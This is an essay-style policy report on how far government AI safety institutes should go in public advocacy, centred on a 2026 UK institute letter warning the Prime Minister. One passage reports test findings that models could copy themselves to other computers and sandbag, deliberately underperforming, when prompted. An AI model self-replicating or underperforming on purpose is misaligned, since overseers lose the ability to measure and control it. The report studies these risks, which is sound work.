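# How far government AI safety institutes should go in public advocacy

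## What AI safety institutes do and the kinds of public statement they make

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models, studies their risks and shares its findings with officials, developers and, to varying degrees, the public. The United States and Britain announced the first two in the same week of November 2023. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries.

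Staff at these institutes often see a model before the public does. When they publish a test result, ministers, journalists and lawmakers tend to ask how dangerous the model is and what anyone should do about it, which the test did not address. If the institute declines to answer, people who know less may answer instead. But an institute that answers freely may come to look like a campaigner or a mouthpiece for the government that funds it, and people who see it that way may stop believing its measurements too. How far an institute should go therefore depends largely on its credibility, meaning how readily an audience changes its beliefs because of what the institute reports.

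Most of the experience so far comes from the two oldest institutes, in Britain and the United States. The British institute opened as the AI Safety Institute, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It describes itself on its website as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since late 2026. It is much smaller than AISI. The Associated Press, in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), put its allocation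 at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget.

### From access to published report

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. To run one, an institute needs access to the model. It needs nobody's permission if the developer has published the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. CAISI, for example, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. For a closed model, the developer has to agree to give access, and no law in Britain or America obliges it to.

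NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a 2026 announcement of terms with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, illustrates what developers agree to. CAISI may test models before and after release. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about what a model could do with broken safeguards if it refuses every dangerous request. Some testing takes place in classified settings and includes evaluators from other agencies. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes black-box access, where testers send queries and read the replies, from white-box access, where they can also examine the model's internals. It suggests that thorough evaluation may need more than the query access companies usually volunteer.

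Researchers then test the model, perhaps by giving it a simulated company network to break into, or by comparing how well people carry out a task with and without its help. The second design measures "uplift", and its methods are still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft, open for public comment until February. Because a model can fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next, testers run it many times and count the successes. They also have to give it good prompts and suitable tools, or they will underestimate what it can do. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper, lists evaluators' tendency to underestimate systems among the problems for the new institute to work on.

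Institutes usually share results with the developer and government first, so that the developer can strengthen its safeguards. They may publish the results afterwards, but don't have to. British ministers promised in the founding paper that AISI would "appropriately share its findings", but did not specify who would decide what was appropriate. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of its 2026 agreements, including some of models that were still unreleased, and it can publish little about a model the developer has not announced. The findings that institutes do publish can be quite plain. In 2026, for instance, AISI reported that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

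### Why the testers are not regulators

Neither AISI nor CAISI can approve or ban a model. In AISI's founding paper, ministers said that evaluations are not pass/fail tests, that AISI would not designate any system "safe", and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. They reasoned that evaluations may miss some of what a model can do, so a certificate of safety would claim more than the tests can support.

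Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, gave a different reason for not regulating in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the transcript of an interview at a Washington think tank. She said existing regulators already had authority over many uses of AI, such as lending and hiring decisions. Her institute dealt with the underlying models, a subject so new and fast-moving that staff had to be nimble, and this was "why we're not a regulatory organization". Another reason, which officials have less cause to mention, is presumably that a company takes less risk in handing over an unreleased model with its safeguards off if the recipient cannot fine it.

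The arrangement leaves AISI dependent on developers and foreign governments for access to models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that the American developer Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* covered that report when it came up in the House of Commons. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked American companies to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access resumed after 17 days, and conclude that AISI can no longer take it for granted. An institute that angers a developer or a foreign government with a public statement may therefore lose access to the next model, with no legal remedy.

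The European Union's AI Office tests models and also enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It can demand information from developers and impose sanctions. A warning from the office can be the first step towards a penalty, and people will read it that way.

### Founding mandates and legal status

One sentence of AISI's founding paper sets out its mandate on policy: the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". This prevents AISI from deciding regulation, but not from recommending a rule or arguing for one in public. In the same paper, ministers set a stricter limit on the international scientific report on AI risks, for which AISI was to provide the secretariat. They wrote that the report "will not make policy or regulatory recommendations", but put no such bar on the institute itself. They expected the institute's research to inform policymaking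 at home and abroad, and among its possible projects they listed proposing best practices for developers, which comes close to recommending what companies should do.

The paper did separate research from policy. AISI took over the research team of an earlier government taskforce, while the taskforce's policy work, on uses of AI in public services and on national capabilities, stayed with the department. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, was blunter in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* in February 2025, saying that AISI's people "are not politicians – nor should they be". The split has since become less clear. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* announced that Leung would be both Vice-Chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

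The American founding documents have no counterpart to the British sentence. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) describes standards, testing environments and the evaluation of advanced models, all in support of an executive order that President Biden had signed that week. It does not address whether the institute might advise on regulation. A few months later, in the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, a White House adviser welcomed Kelly's appointment by saying that she would "continue to advance the President's agenda on AI". Such compliments are ordinary in Washington, but this one tied a measurement body to one president's programme before the body had begun its measurement work. The strategy that followed in May 2024, summarised in NIST's *U.S.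 Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, was more technical. Its goals were to advance the science, spread good practice and support coordination.

Under the next administration, the center's mandate came to include a policy position. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's current description of its duties, lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of national security risks, much as before. It also lists representing American interests abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) included shaping the international environment in favour of American AI among the center's focus areas. American staff therefore have a standing instruction to take a side on foreign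 regulation, while also being responsible for assessing the products that such regulation would cover.

Neither institute began as a statutory body, whose existence, duties and powers are set out in legislation that a minister alone cannot change. The 2023 paper placed bias and discrimination among AISI's early evaluation priorities. In February 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, a change that required no vote. In America, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, after which the institute's survival depended on the Commerce Department.

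Most other institutes have a similar legal basis. Japan's operates inside an existing public agency for information technology, and Canada's inside a government department. Singapore designated a university research centre as its institute. France linked several existing bodies without creating a new legal entity. The two main exceptions are South Korea and the EU. South Korea's framework law on AI, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute under the science minister. The European Commission set up the EU's AI Office by decision, but the office's powers over developers come from the AI Act.

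### Six kinds of statement

Suppose an institute tests whether a model can attack a simulated company network, and the model completes the attack in 3 of 10 runs. This example is invented, but it resembles findings that AISI publishes. The institute's staff could then make six kinds of statement, each further from the test result than the one before.

| Kind of statement | What the institute might say or do |
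|---|---|
| Measured result | "The model completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs." |
| Risk judgement | "Criminals with little training could probably use this model to break into poorly defended networks." |
| Comparison of policy options | "Delaying release would give defenders time to repair their systems. Limiting release to vetted customers would also slow criminals down, but would shut out small security firms. Releasing now would rely on the developer's own safeguards." |
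| Policy recommendation | "Developers should limit models with this capability to vetted customers." |
| Advocacy | The director repeats the recommendation in articles and speeches for months, and presses lawmakers to pass a bill that contains it. |
| Partisan statement | "The last government ignored this danger. Only the present one will keep the country safe." |

Even the measured result involves some judgement. If the ten runs are independent and have the same chance of success, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance runs from about 7 to 65 per cent, so "3 of 10" is compatible with a model that rarely succeeds and with one that usually does. The test's designers also decided whether the simulated network had defenders watching it and how long the model could keep trying. But another team with the same model and set-up can repeat the test to check whether the institute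 reported it correctly.

A risk judgement cannot be checked as directly as a test result. It depends on facts from outside the test, about who the attackers are, what they can already do without AI and how well real networks are defended. Competent people will weigh these facts differently, though events may later prove one of them right. To compare policy options, staff must also predict how companies, criminals and customers would respond to each measure. They must choose which options to include, and that choice can influence the reader as much as any recommendation.

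A policy recommendation involves value judgments. Whether it is worth denying small security firms a useful tool in order to slow down criminals depends on how much one cares about each, and more test runs would not settle it. Advocacy may rest on the same reasoning as a single recommendation, but the institute now wants an outcome, keeps pushing for it, and has a motive to prefer findings that help. A partisan statement is about who deserves power rather than the measure itself.

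A single statement can belong to two of these kinds, and it matters whom the speaker is addressing. In July 2024, during its first year, the American institute published draft voluntary guidance for developers on preventing misuse of advanced models, with seven objectives and 21 best practices. These recommendations were treated as normal standards work, but the same advice addressed to Congress as the text of a bill would have caused a different reaction. In the same interview, Kelly's host asked what she would say to people who think that safety requires slowing AI research down. She replied that safety promotes trust, trust promotes adoption and adoption drives innovation, and that her department saw no conflict between the goals. She did not say that a pause would be a mistake, but she was stating the administration's view on a policy question, not the result of an evaluation.

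### Pielke's four roles

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles experts can take with policymakers. A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in how they are used. A science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions but leaves the decision to them. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, ideally to one option. An honest broker of policy alternatives tries to widen or clarify the choice by setting out the options and their probable consequences, so that others can choose according to their own values.

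Pielke thought the best role for an expert depends on the situation. When people share a goal and the facts are fairly certain, information can settle what to do. In his example, a group of people learn that a tornado is approaching. They all want to live, so a science arbiter serves them well by telling them where it is heading. Abortion is his opposite case, since no finding will bring the two sides together. There, he argued, an expert who wants to be useful has to choose between advocacy and honest brokering. AI policy resembles both cases. Nearly everybody wants to keep criminals out of hospital networks, but people disagree deeply about how much innovation to give up for it, and the facts are uncertain as well.

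His roles fit the six kinds of statement fairly closely. Both the pure scientist and the science arbiter can report measured results, though an institute that tests models because ministers need to know about them is closer to the arbiter. The arbiter can also make risk judgements, as long as the question is factual ("could untrained criminals use this?"). A speaker who says "this is too dangerous" has decided how much danger is acceptable, which goes beyond the arbiter's role. The honest broker compares policy options, and the issue advocate makes recommendations and engages in advocacy. Partisan statements fit none of the roles, because one can advocate a measure without caring which party adopts it.

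Pielke worried most about what he called stealth issue advocacy, in which an expert pushes a policy while appearing only to report the science. An AI institute could do this without recommending anything. It could report that "the model can hack company networks" and leave out that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, with no defenders present. It could also hold the result back until the week of a parliamentary vote. A rule against recommendations would not prevent this and may encourage it, since staff with strong views would have no open way to express them.

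The phrase "honest broker" is also used more loosely. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI could be an honest broker because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers, by which they mean that it could be neutral between countries. An institute could be neutral in this way without ever setting out policy options the way Pielke's honest broker does.

### Rules that already bind staff

AISI's staff work inside a government department, and those who are civil servants are bound by the Civil Service Code, which ministers must publish under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. The Code's core values are integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Political impartiality means that civil servants must serve the government of the day, whatever its party, in a way that would let a future government of another party trust them equally. They may not let party considerations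 determine what they do, use official resources for party purposes, or let their own political views determine their advice.

This forbids partisan statements, but not risk judgements, comparisons or recommendations, and giving ministers candid advice in private is a large part of a civil servant's job. Public statements are more restricted. The Code forbids unauthorised disclosure of official information and requires ministerial authority for contact with the media. Separate guidance on evidence to select committees, the groups of MPs and peers who scrutinise departments, tells officials to keep to facts and explanation and to avoid debating the merits of alternative policies where the subject is politically contentious. The British rules therefore mostly control whether AISI has permission to speak, and requiring it to be impartial between parties does not make it independent of the government.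 If ministers approve, AISI can publish a recommendation and even campaign for government policy, as long as the campaign does not become a party one. If they disapprove, it may have to keep quiet about a risk judgement even when all its scientists agree on it.

In the United States, the Hatch Act of 1939 forbids federal employees to use their official authority to affect an election result, and bars most of them from political activity while on duty or in a federal building. The regulations define political activity as activity directed at the success or failure of a party, a candidate for partisan office or a partisan political group. A CAISI scientist would violate the Act by using an official account to urge people to vote against a senator, but not by writing that Congress should license powerful models. An official who praised the President's AI policy without connecting it to an election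 would generally not violate it either. The Act therefore covers only some of the statements that count as partisan in this report.

Limits on lobbying with public money cover some other public statements. A federal statute dating from 1919 forbids spending appropriated funds to influence legislators for or against a measure, unless Congress has authorised it or the communication goes through proper official channels. The Justice Department has read the statute as aimed mainly at large publicly funded campaigns that urge citizens to press Congress. Congress also adds clauses to spending bills against "publicity or propaganda", and its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, rules on breaches. In 2015 the auditors found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken these restrictions while promoting a rule on water pollution. The agency had circulated a supportive message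 through social media without making clear to readers that it had written the message, and had linked to outside pages that asked people to contact Congress. The auditors did not object to the agency defending its own rule in public.

An American institute may therefore publish and explain a recommendation, and may answer questions from a congressional committee. It may not spend public money to get voters to lobby for the recommendation. As in Britain, it also needs permission for some statements, because the White House budget office normally clears an agency's testimony and its views on pending bills.

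In both countries, then, the law has few rules on risk judgements, comparisons of options and recommendations, and leaves them to whoever runs the department. It also restricts politicians much less than staff. A British minister or an American commerce secretary can publicly present a carefully qualified result, such as 3 runs in 10, as proof that their own side was right, and the scientists who ran the test have no right of reply.

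## The British institute's warning to the Prime Minister, November 2026

On 29 November 2026 the directors of AISI warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI might advance faster than people could control it. The next day he read parts of their letter to a committee of MPs, had it published, and used it to open a diplomatic campaign for international limits on AI. AISI was known for its test results, but its directors were now judging where the technology as a whole was heading, and the Prime Minister was using their judgement to support his own policies.

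### The new name and the Trends Report

Less than two years earlier, ministers had tried to take AISI out of political argument. Peter Kyle announced its new name in Munich in February 2025. Days before, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked heavy regulation of AI, and Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the closing declaration. Kyle told his Munich audience that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took bias and free speech out of AISI's remit and gave it a new team to work on criminal misuse with the Home Office. In the same press release, the department announced an agreement with Anthropic, a developer whose models AISI tests, on using AI to help the economy grow.

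Some critics objected to what ministers had dropped. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, was concerned that AISI would no longer look at bias. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, didn't mind the new name, but it argued in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* that a body concerned only with misuse would overlook models that malfunction on their own, for instance while running a power grid. It compared this to caring who flies an aeroplane but not whether the aeroplane is sound.

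The second objection fits the press release better than AISI's actual programme. In November 2023, the government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed risks for the institute to explore, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. Kyle cut the lower end of that range but kept loss of control. He told the Munich audience that AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, so a warning about this was within the remit both before and after the name change. Kyle presented the removal of bias as keeping scientists out of politics, but choosing which harms deserve official attention is itself a political decision.

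The next major publication from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, mainly reported measurements. The government presented it as evidence for decision-makers, not as policy recommendations. AISI tested whether models could carry out the steps needed to copy themselves onto other computers, known as self-replication. Success rates on these tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The researchers also found that models could sometimes sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when prompted to. They had no evidence of models attempting either self-replication or sandbagging spontaneously.

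AISI published the jump from 5 to 60 per cent, which on its own would probably frighten readers, together with the last sentence, which on its own would calm them. A body can do little more to guard against the stealth advocacy that Pielke described. AISI still had to choose which trends to feature, and some of those it chose bear directly on loss of control. The report therefore provided background for the letter without making the letter's argument. It described what models could do in tests and left open how worried anyone should be about the next generation.

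### What the directors told Burnham

AISI's website attributes the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) to the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The letter begins with the use of AI to build AI. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a companion paper published the next day, explains how this works. Developers have AI agents write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments. In some projects the agents also propose and test ideas, though people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. A more capable model can do more of this research, which can in turn lead to a still more capable model. If this cycle ran without any human involvement, it would be what researchers call recursive self-improvement.

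In the letter, de Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that companies were already using AI in this way and that there was evidence it was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" whether this would end in full self-improvement. According to a detailed summary of AISI's case in the business magazine Inc. Russia, the institute drew on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research groups. Anthropic's Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work on 26 per cent of the company's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing almost six eight-hour days of agent work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

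The figures show large changes in how much work AI does, but they don't measure how much faster the field moves as a result. Twelve times as many agent hours won't produce twelve times as many discoveries if most of the extra hours go into uninformative experiments. According to Inc. Russia, AISI itself cautioned that much of the data came from the developers' internal assessments, and that progress might slow for lack of computing power or training data, or because models are poor at interpreting ambiguous results. The figures are good evidence that research practice has changed, but weaker evidence of how quickly capabilities will grow.

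AISI's concern applied even to partial automation. If AI agents write more code than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other AI systems, and mistakes that these miss can affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments learn late what the models can do. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which summarised a report by Politico, the directors wrote that evidence of recursive self-improvement might appear only after the process had begun. This is an argument for acting early, but it also makes the warning hard to test, because a lack of evidence wouldn't show that self-improvement isn't happening.

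Their second subject was whether existing methods could control such systems. A Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, quoted the directors as saying that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for substantially more capable systems. HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German summary of the coverage, adds that the directors knew of no method that fully ensures models act as their developers intend.

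In their conclusion, the directors said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The sentence hedges twice, with "highly uncertain" and "could", and gives no probability. British intelligence analysts use a common scale on which "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent and "likely" roughly 55 to 75. "Could" is not on that scale, because it fits any probability above zero. Someone who put the chance of losing control at 2 per cent could agree with the sentence, and so could someone who put it at 60 per cent. The directors may well have had no defensible number to give, but a Prime Minister needs some idea of the size of a risk to decide how much to spend on it, and the sentence does not give him one.

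### What Burnham did with the letter

Burnham had not been an obvious audience for the warning. When an MP asked him about AI in the Commons in September, he agreed that it posed risks to national security and added that it might also help keep the country safer. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he told MPs in November that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet. On Friday 27 November, a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday, received the letter on Sunday, and appeared on Monday before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the MPs who chair the other Commons committees.

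The transcript, the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), shows which words were Burnham's and which were the directors'. He read out two passages with their expressions of uncertainty intact, and between them added in his own voice that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Many news readers would have thought that AISI had said this. Reuters attributed the phrase to the letter, while the Associated Press correctly attributed it to Burnham. The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 made the opposite mistake in *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), giving the directors' conclusion as Burnham's own and omitting that they were highly uncertain of it.

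"Highly uncertain" and "a lot closer" would lead a reader to different conclusions. The directors described a possibility whose extent they couldn't estimate, while Burnham described a trend. He may have been right, and the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI support him somewhat, but if the trend stalls in 2027, people may remember AISI as the body that got it wrong. He later told the committee that the world was at a "tipping point", and his office used the same phrase in its press release.

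He also presented the letter alongside unrelated evidence. He said that people using AI tools appeared to be behind the attack on the benefits department, and that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, and reports can rise because victims have become better at recognising AI or more willing to report it. More importantly, a criminal's use of AI to break into a government network isn't evidence that AI is close to escaping human control. The two risks call for different defences, but a listener could easily have taken the attack as confirmation of the letter.

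Burnham then proposed four principles: people must keep control of AI at every level, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, and AI must be a force for good. Britain would take these principles into its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) named the intended agreement the Manchester Compact and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. It also gave AISI two new jobs, which were to offer its expertise to other countries and, before the G20 met in Miami, to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

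*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), committee member Liam Byrne's fuller account of the exchange, reports Burnham saying that his intervention had "come from the AI Security Institute" and also crediting his conversations with AI companies and other leaders. This could mean that AISI supplied the evidence, or that it supplied the policy. Ministers often leave this vague, since a policy is easier to defend when it seems to follow from the science. But Burnham's policy doesn't follow from the passages he read out. Someone could accept every word of them and still prefer a treaty among a few countries to a G20 compact, or stronger domestic regulation, or more research before doing anything.

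### Was it advocacy?

The statements that Burnham read out or reporters quoted can be sorted by the kinds set out earlier, together with what he added.

| Statement | Speaker | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Developers use AI to build AI, and this appears to be speeding up their work. | AISI's directors | Close to a measured result, though developers supplied much of the data |
| Today's safety techniques have significant limitations. | AISI's directors | Summary of results, with a judgement about which limitations are significant |
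| Nobody has reliable evidence that the techniques will be adequate for much stronger systems. | AISI's directors | Risk judgement |
| On the current course, capabilities could outrun oversight and control. | AISI's directors | Risk judgement |
| Recursive self-improvement has come a lot closer. | Burnham | Risk judgement |
| Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. | Burnham | Policy recommendation |

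In the fourth row, "on the current course" implies that there are other courses, and few people who read that the current one may end in a loss of control will want to stay on it. The words don't favour any particular alternative, so I don't think they are a recommendation in disguise, though a critic could call them one.

A stronger version of the charge is that the letter was part of a campaign for guardrails and that AISI was one of the campaigners. That weekend AISI produced both the letter and a primer that covers actions developers could take. It also had draft voluntary standards due within weeks on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research and managing risk. The Prime Minister had told MPs that he took "considerable advice" before speaking, so the directors may have known how he would use their letter.

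The standards are the best evidence for this, because when AISI publishes a draft standard it is recommending what developers should do, and its staff will have some interest in seeing governments and companies adopt it. The rest of the charge is weaker. One letter to the head of its own government isn't a sustained effort, whatever AISI asked for in it. The campaign was Burnham's, since he chose the principles, the G20 and the name, and he can drop all three without asking AISI.

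AISI's defenders would also reply that warning ministers is its job. The government created the institute to find out whether advanced AI was dangerous, and named loss of control as one of the dangers from the start. If its directors had reached the same conclusions but kept them to themselves, ministers could fairly have questioned why they were funding it. The Civil Service Code supports this argument, since it calls for officials to give honest advice even when it is unwelcome.

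That reply is convincing about warning ministers, but it doesn't explain why the public had to hear the warning too. A private letter would have been enough to inform ministers, and it would have spared AISI any suspicion of trying to influence voters. But the directors didn't make the decision to publish. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter. His office posted its own copy that afternoon (AI Security Institute, 2026). It published *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026) as a separate document that evening, so that people could read what the officials wrote separately from what the politician wrote.

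When ministers publish AISI's advice, readers can check a politician's claims against the original. In this case, they would find that one much-repeated phrase wasn't in the passages Burnham quoted. But ministers can also choose which advice to publish. Suppose AISI sends the Prime Minister several letters a year, some alarming and some reassuring. If he publishes only those that suit his plans, the public will get a distorted picture even though each letter is honest. Nobody has shown that Burnham did this, but outsiders can't rule it out unless AISI publishes such assessments on a fixed schedule or Parliament can demand them.

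Parliament already offers a partial remedy. AISI gave evidence in public alongside senior officials in October 2026, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and then representatives of four AI companies (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). MPs chose the subject and the questions, but the rules on evidence to committees still limited what AISI's staff could say about contested policies.

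### Who decides what is adequate?

The directors' sentence about safety techniques raises a harder problem than the charge of advocacy. Saying that there is no reliable evidence that a technique will be adequate requires a standard of reliability and a standard of adequacy, and tests can't determine either one. For example, a safeguard that blocks 999 out of 1,000 dangerous requests may be adequate if the requests are for help with writing spam, but it is far from adequate if thousands of people are asking for help with making a pathogen.

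Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. The American philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic version in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, but no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Deciding how bad a mistake would be is a value judgement, so scientists make value judgements when they do science, not only when they give advice.

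A little arithmetic shows how this applies to AISI. Let *p* be the probability that today's safety techniques will fail on much stronger systems. Let *M* be the harm if they fail and nobody gave a warning, and *F* the cost of a warning that turns out to be false, such as delayed medicines or lost investment. If the aim is to keep the expected cost down, one should give the warning when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as saying when

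*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the directors should warn once they think failure is more likely than not. If a missed danger is 19 times as bad, they should warn at any probability above 5 per cent. Two officials who agree on the test results and the probability of failure may therefore still disagree about whether to send the letter. This assumes, optimistically, that a warning prevents the harm. A less effective warning would change the threshold, but the threshold would still depend on how bad a missed danger is relative to a false alarm.

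Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, objected in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people, who know what is at stake, decide what to do with it. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 20 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20 per cent, and must have decided that the evidence for that was good enough. Later defenders of Jeffrey's side, such as Gregor Betz in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), answered that scientists can hedge their claims until hardly anybody could reasonably doubt them, making the risk of error too small for values to matter.

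"We believe, though remain highly uncertain" is a hedge of this type, and it reduces the value judgement involved. But the more the directors hedge, the safer their statement is and the less it tells Burnham. A sentence that nobody could dispute, such as "AI might or might not become hard to control", would be useless to him. Hedges also tend to get lost when a statement is repeated, as the press coverage showed.

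The sentence about adequacy also puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims the techniques will work. The directors wrote that they had no reliable evidence that the techniques would be adequate. They could perhaps have written, just as truthfully, that they had no reliable evidence that the techniques would fail, but that would have suggested carrying on rather than caution. Engineers who build bridges and regulators who license drugs normally expect the maker to demonstrate safety, while software companies have mostly gone ahead unless there was evidence of failure. AISI was treating advanced AI more like a drug than like ordinary software. I think that was the right choice given what could go wrong, but no evaluation could have established that it was right.

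The philosopher Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), offers a useful way to distinguish a risk judgement from advocacy. She pointed out that values affect science well before the final conclusion. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin disagreed about which ones showed cancer, and how a pathologist classifies a borderline slide depends partly on whether they would rather miss a tumour or report one that isn't there. AI evaluators face the same choice when they score a run in which a model nearly completes an attack. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas separated two ways values can enter. Scientists may properly let the consequences of error affect how much evidence they require, which she called an indirect role. But when they weigh that evidence, they may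 not treat wanting a certain answer as a reason to believe it, which would be a direct role.

By Douglas's test, the directors were entitled to warn Burnham on thinner evidence than they would need for a claim about spam, because losing control of AI would be so much worse. But they would have been wrong to let their wish for a G20 agreement raise their estimate. The letter can read the same in either case, so an outsider can tell which happened only if AISI states the standard it used, such as the failure rate it would count as adequate and for which uses. AISI might also ask ministers to set that standard, since they answer to voters for how much risk the country accepts. AISI would then measure against it, and its judgement would rest less on its directors' own values.

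Ministers decided in 2023 that AISI would never designate a system "safe". If the institute can report that safeguards have not been shown to be adequate but can't report that they are adequate, all its public judgements will be unfavourable. Hostile readers will call this bias, though careful readers will take the restriction into account.

### Ties to ministers, money and Washington

People may dismiss even a sound judgement if those who made it seem partisan. De Zoete has an unusually political past for the head of a technical body. He was a special adviser (a political appointee) to the Conservative minister Michael Gove, then worked for Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. In 2023 he advised the Conservative Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on AI while Sunak's government was founding the institute. Someone looking for a partisan motive would therefore expect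 him to be a poor ally for a Labour Prime Minister. He nevertheless signed a letter that Burnham found very useful, which is some evidence that the concern crosses party lines. It is weaker evidence that he is independent of whoever holds office, because a good adviser learns to be useful to governments of any party.

AISI's formal links with Downing Street are a bigger concern than anyone's previous jobs. In August 2025 the government announced that Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, would also advise the Prime Minister, then Keir Starmer (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025). She was to divide her time between Number 10 and the institute, and report directly to him and the technology secretary. The role's stated purpose was to help Britain prepare for advanced AI and benefit from it, in support of the government's plan for economic growth. By the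 time of the letter she was AISI's Vice-Chair and also held a post with the government's AI Taskforce.

The arrangement helps the Prime Minister hear from someone who understands the tests, and helps AISI learn what he needs to know. But the same person may help to produce the evidence, advise on the policy and then return to an institute whose next findings could undermine that policy. I know of no sign that Leung has shaded a result, but the arrangement can make AISI's findings harder to trust even if every result is sound. People will readily believe AISI if it reports that a model is less dangerous than Burnham has claimed, because it would be contradicting a Prime Minister it has ties to. They will have more reason to question a report that the danger is growing.

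Funding raises a similar suspicion, because an institute that studies a danger gains when the government takes that danger seriously. Critics have made that point about many public bodies. The Prime Minister's Office said that the Budget had provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defences that use AI, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, but it didn't specify AISI's share. The timing offers little support for the suspicion here, because the Budget had already set aside the money when Burnham presented the letter. The letter can't have won those funds, though it may make them harder to cut.

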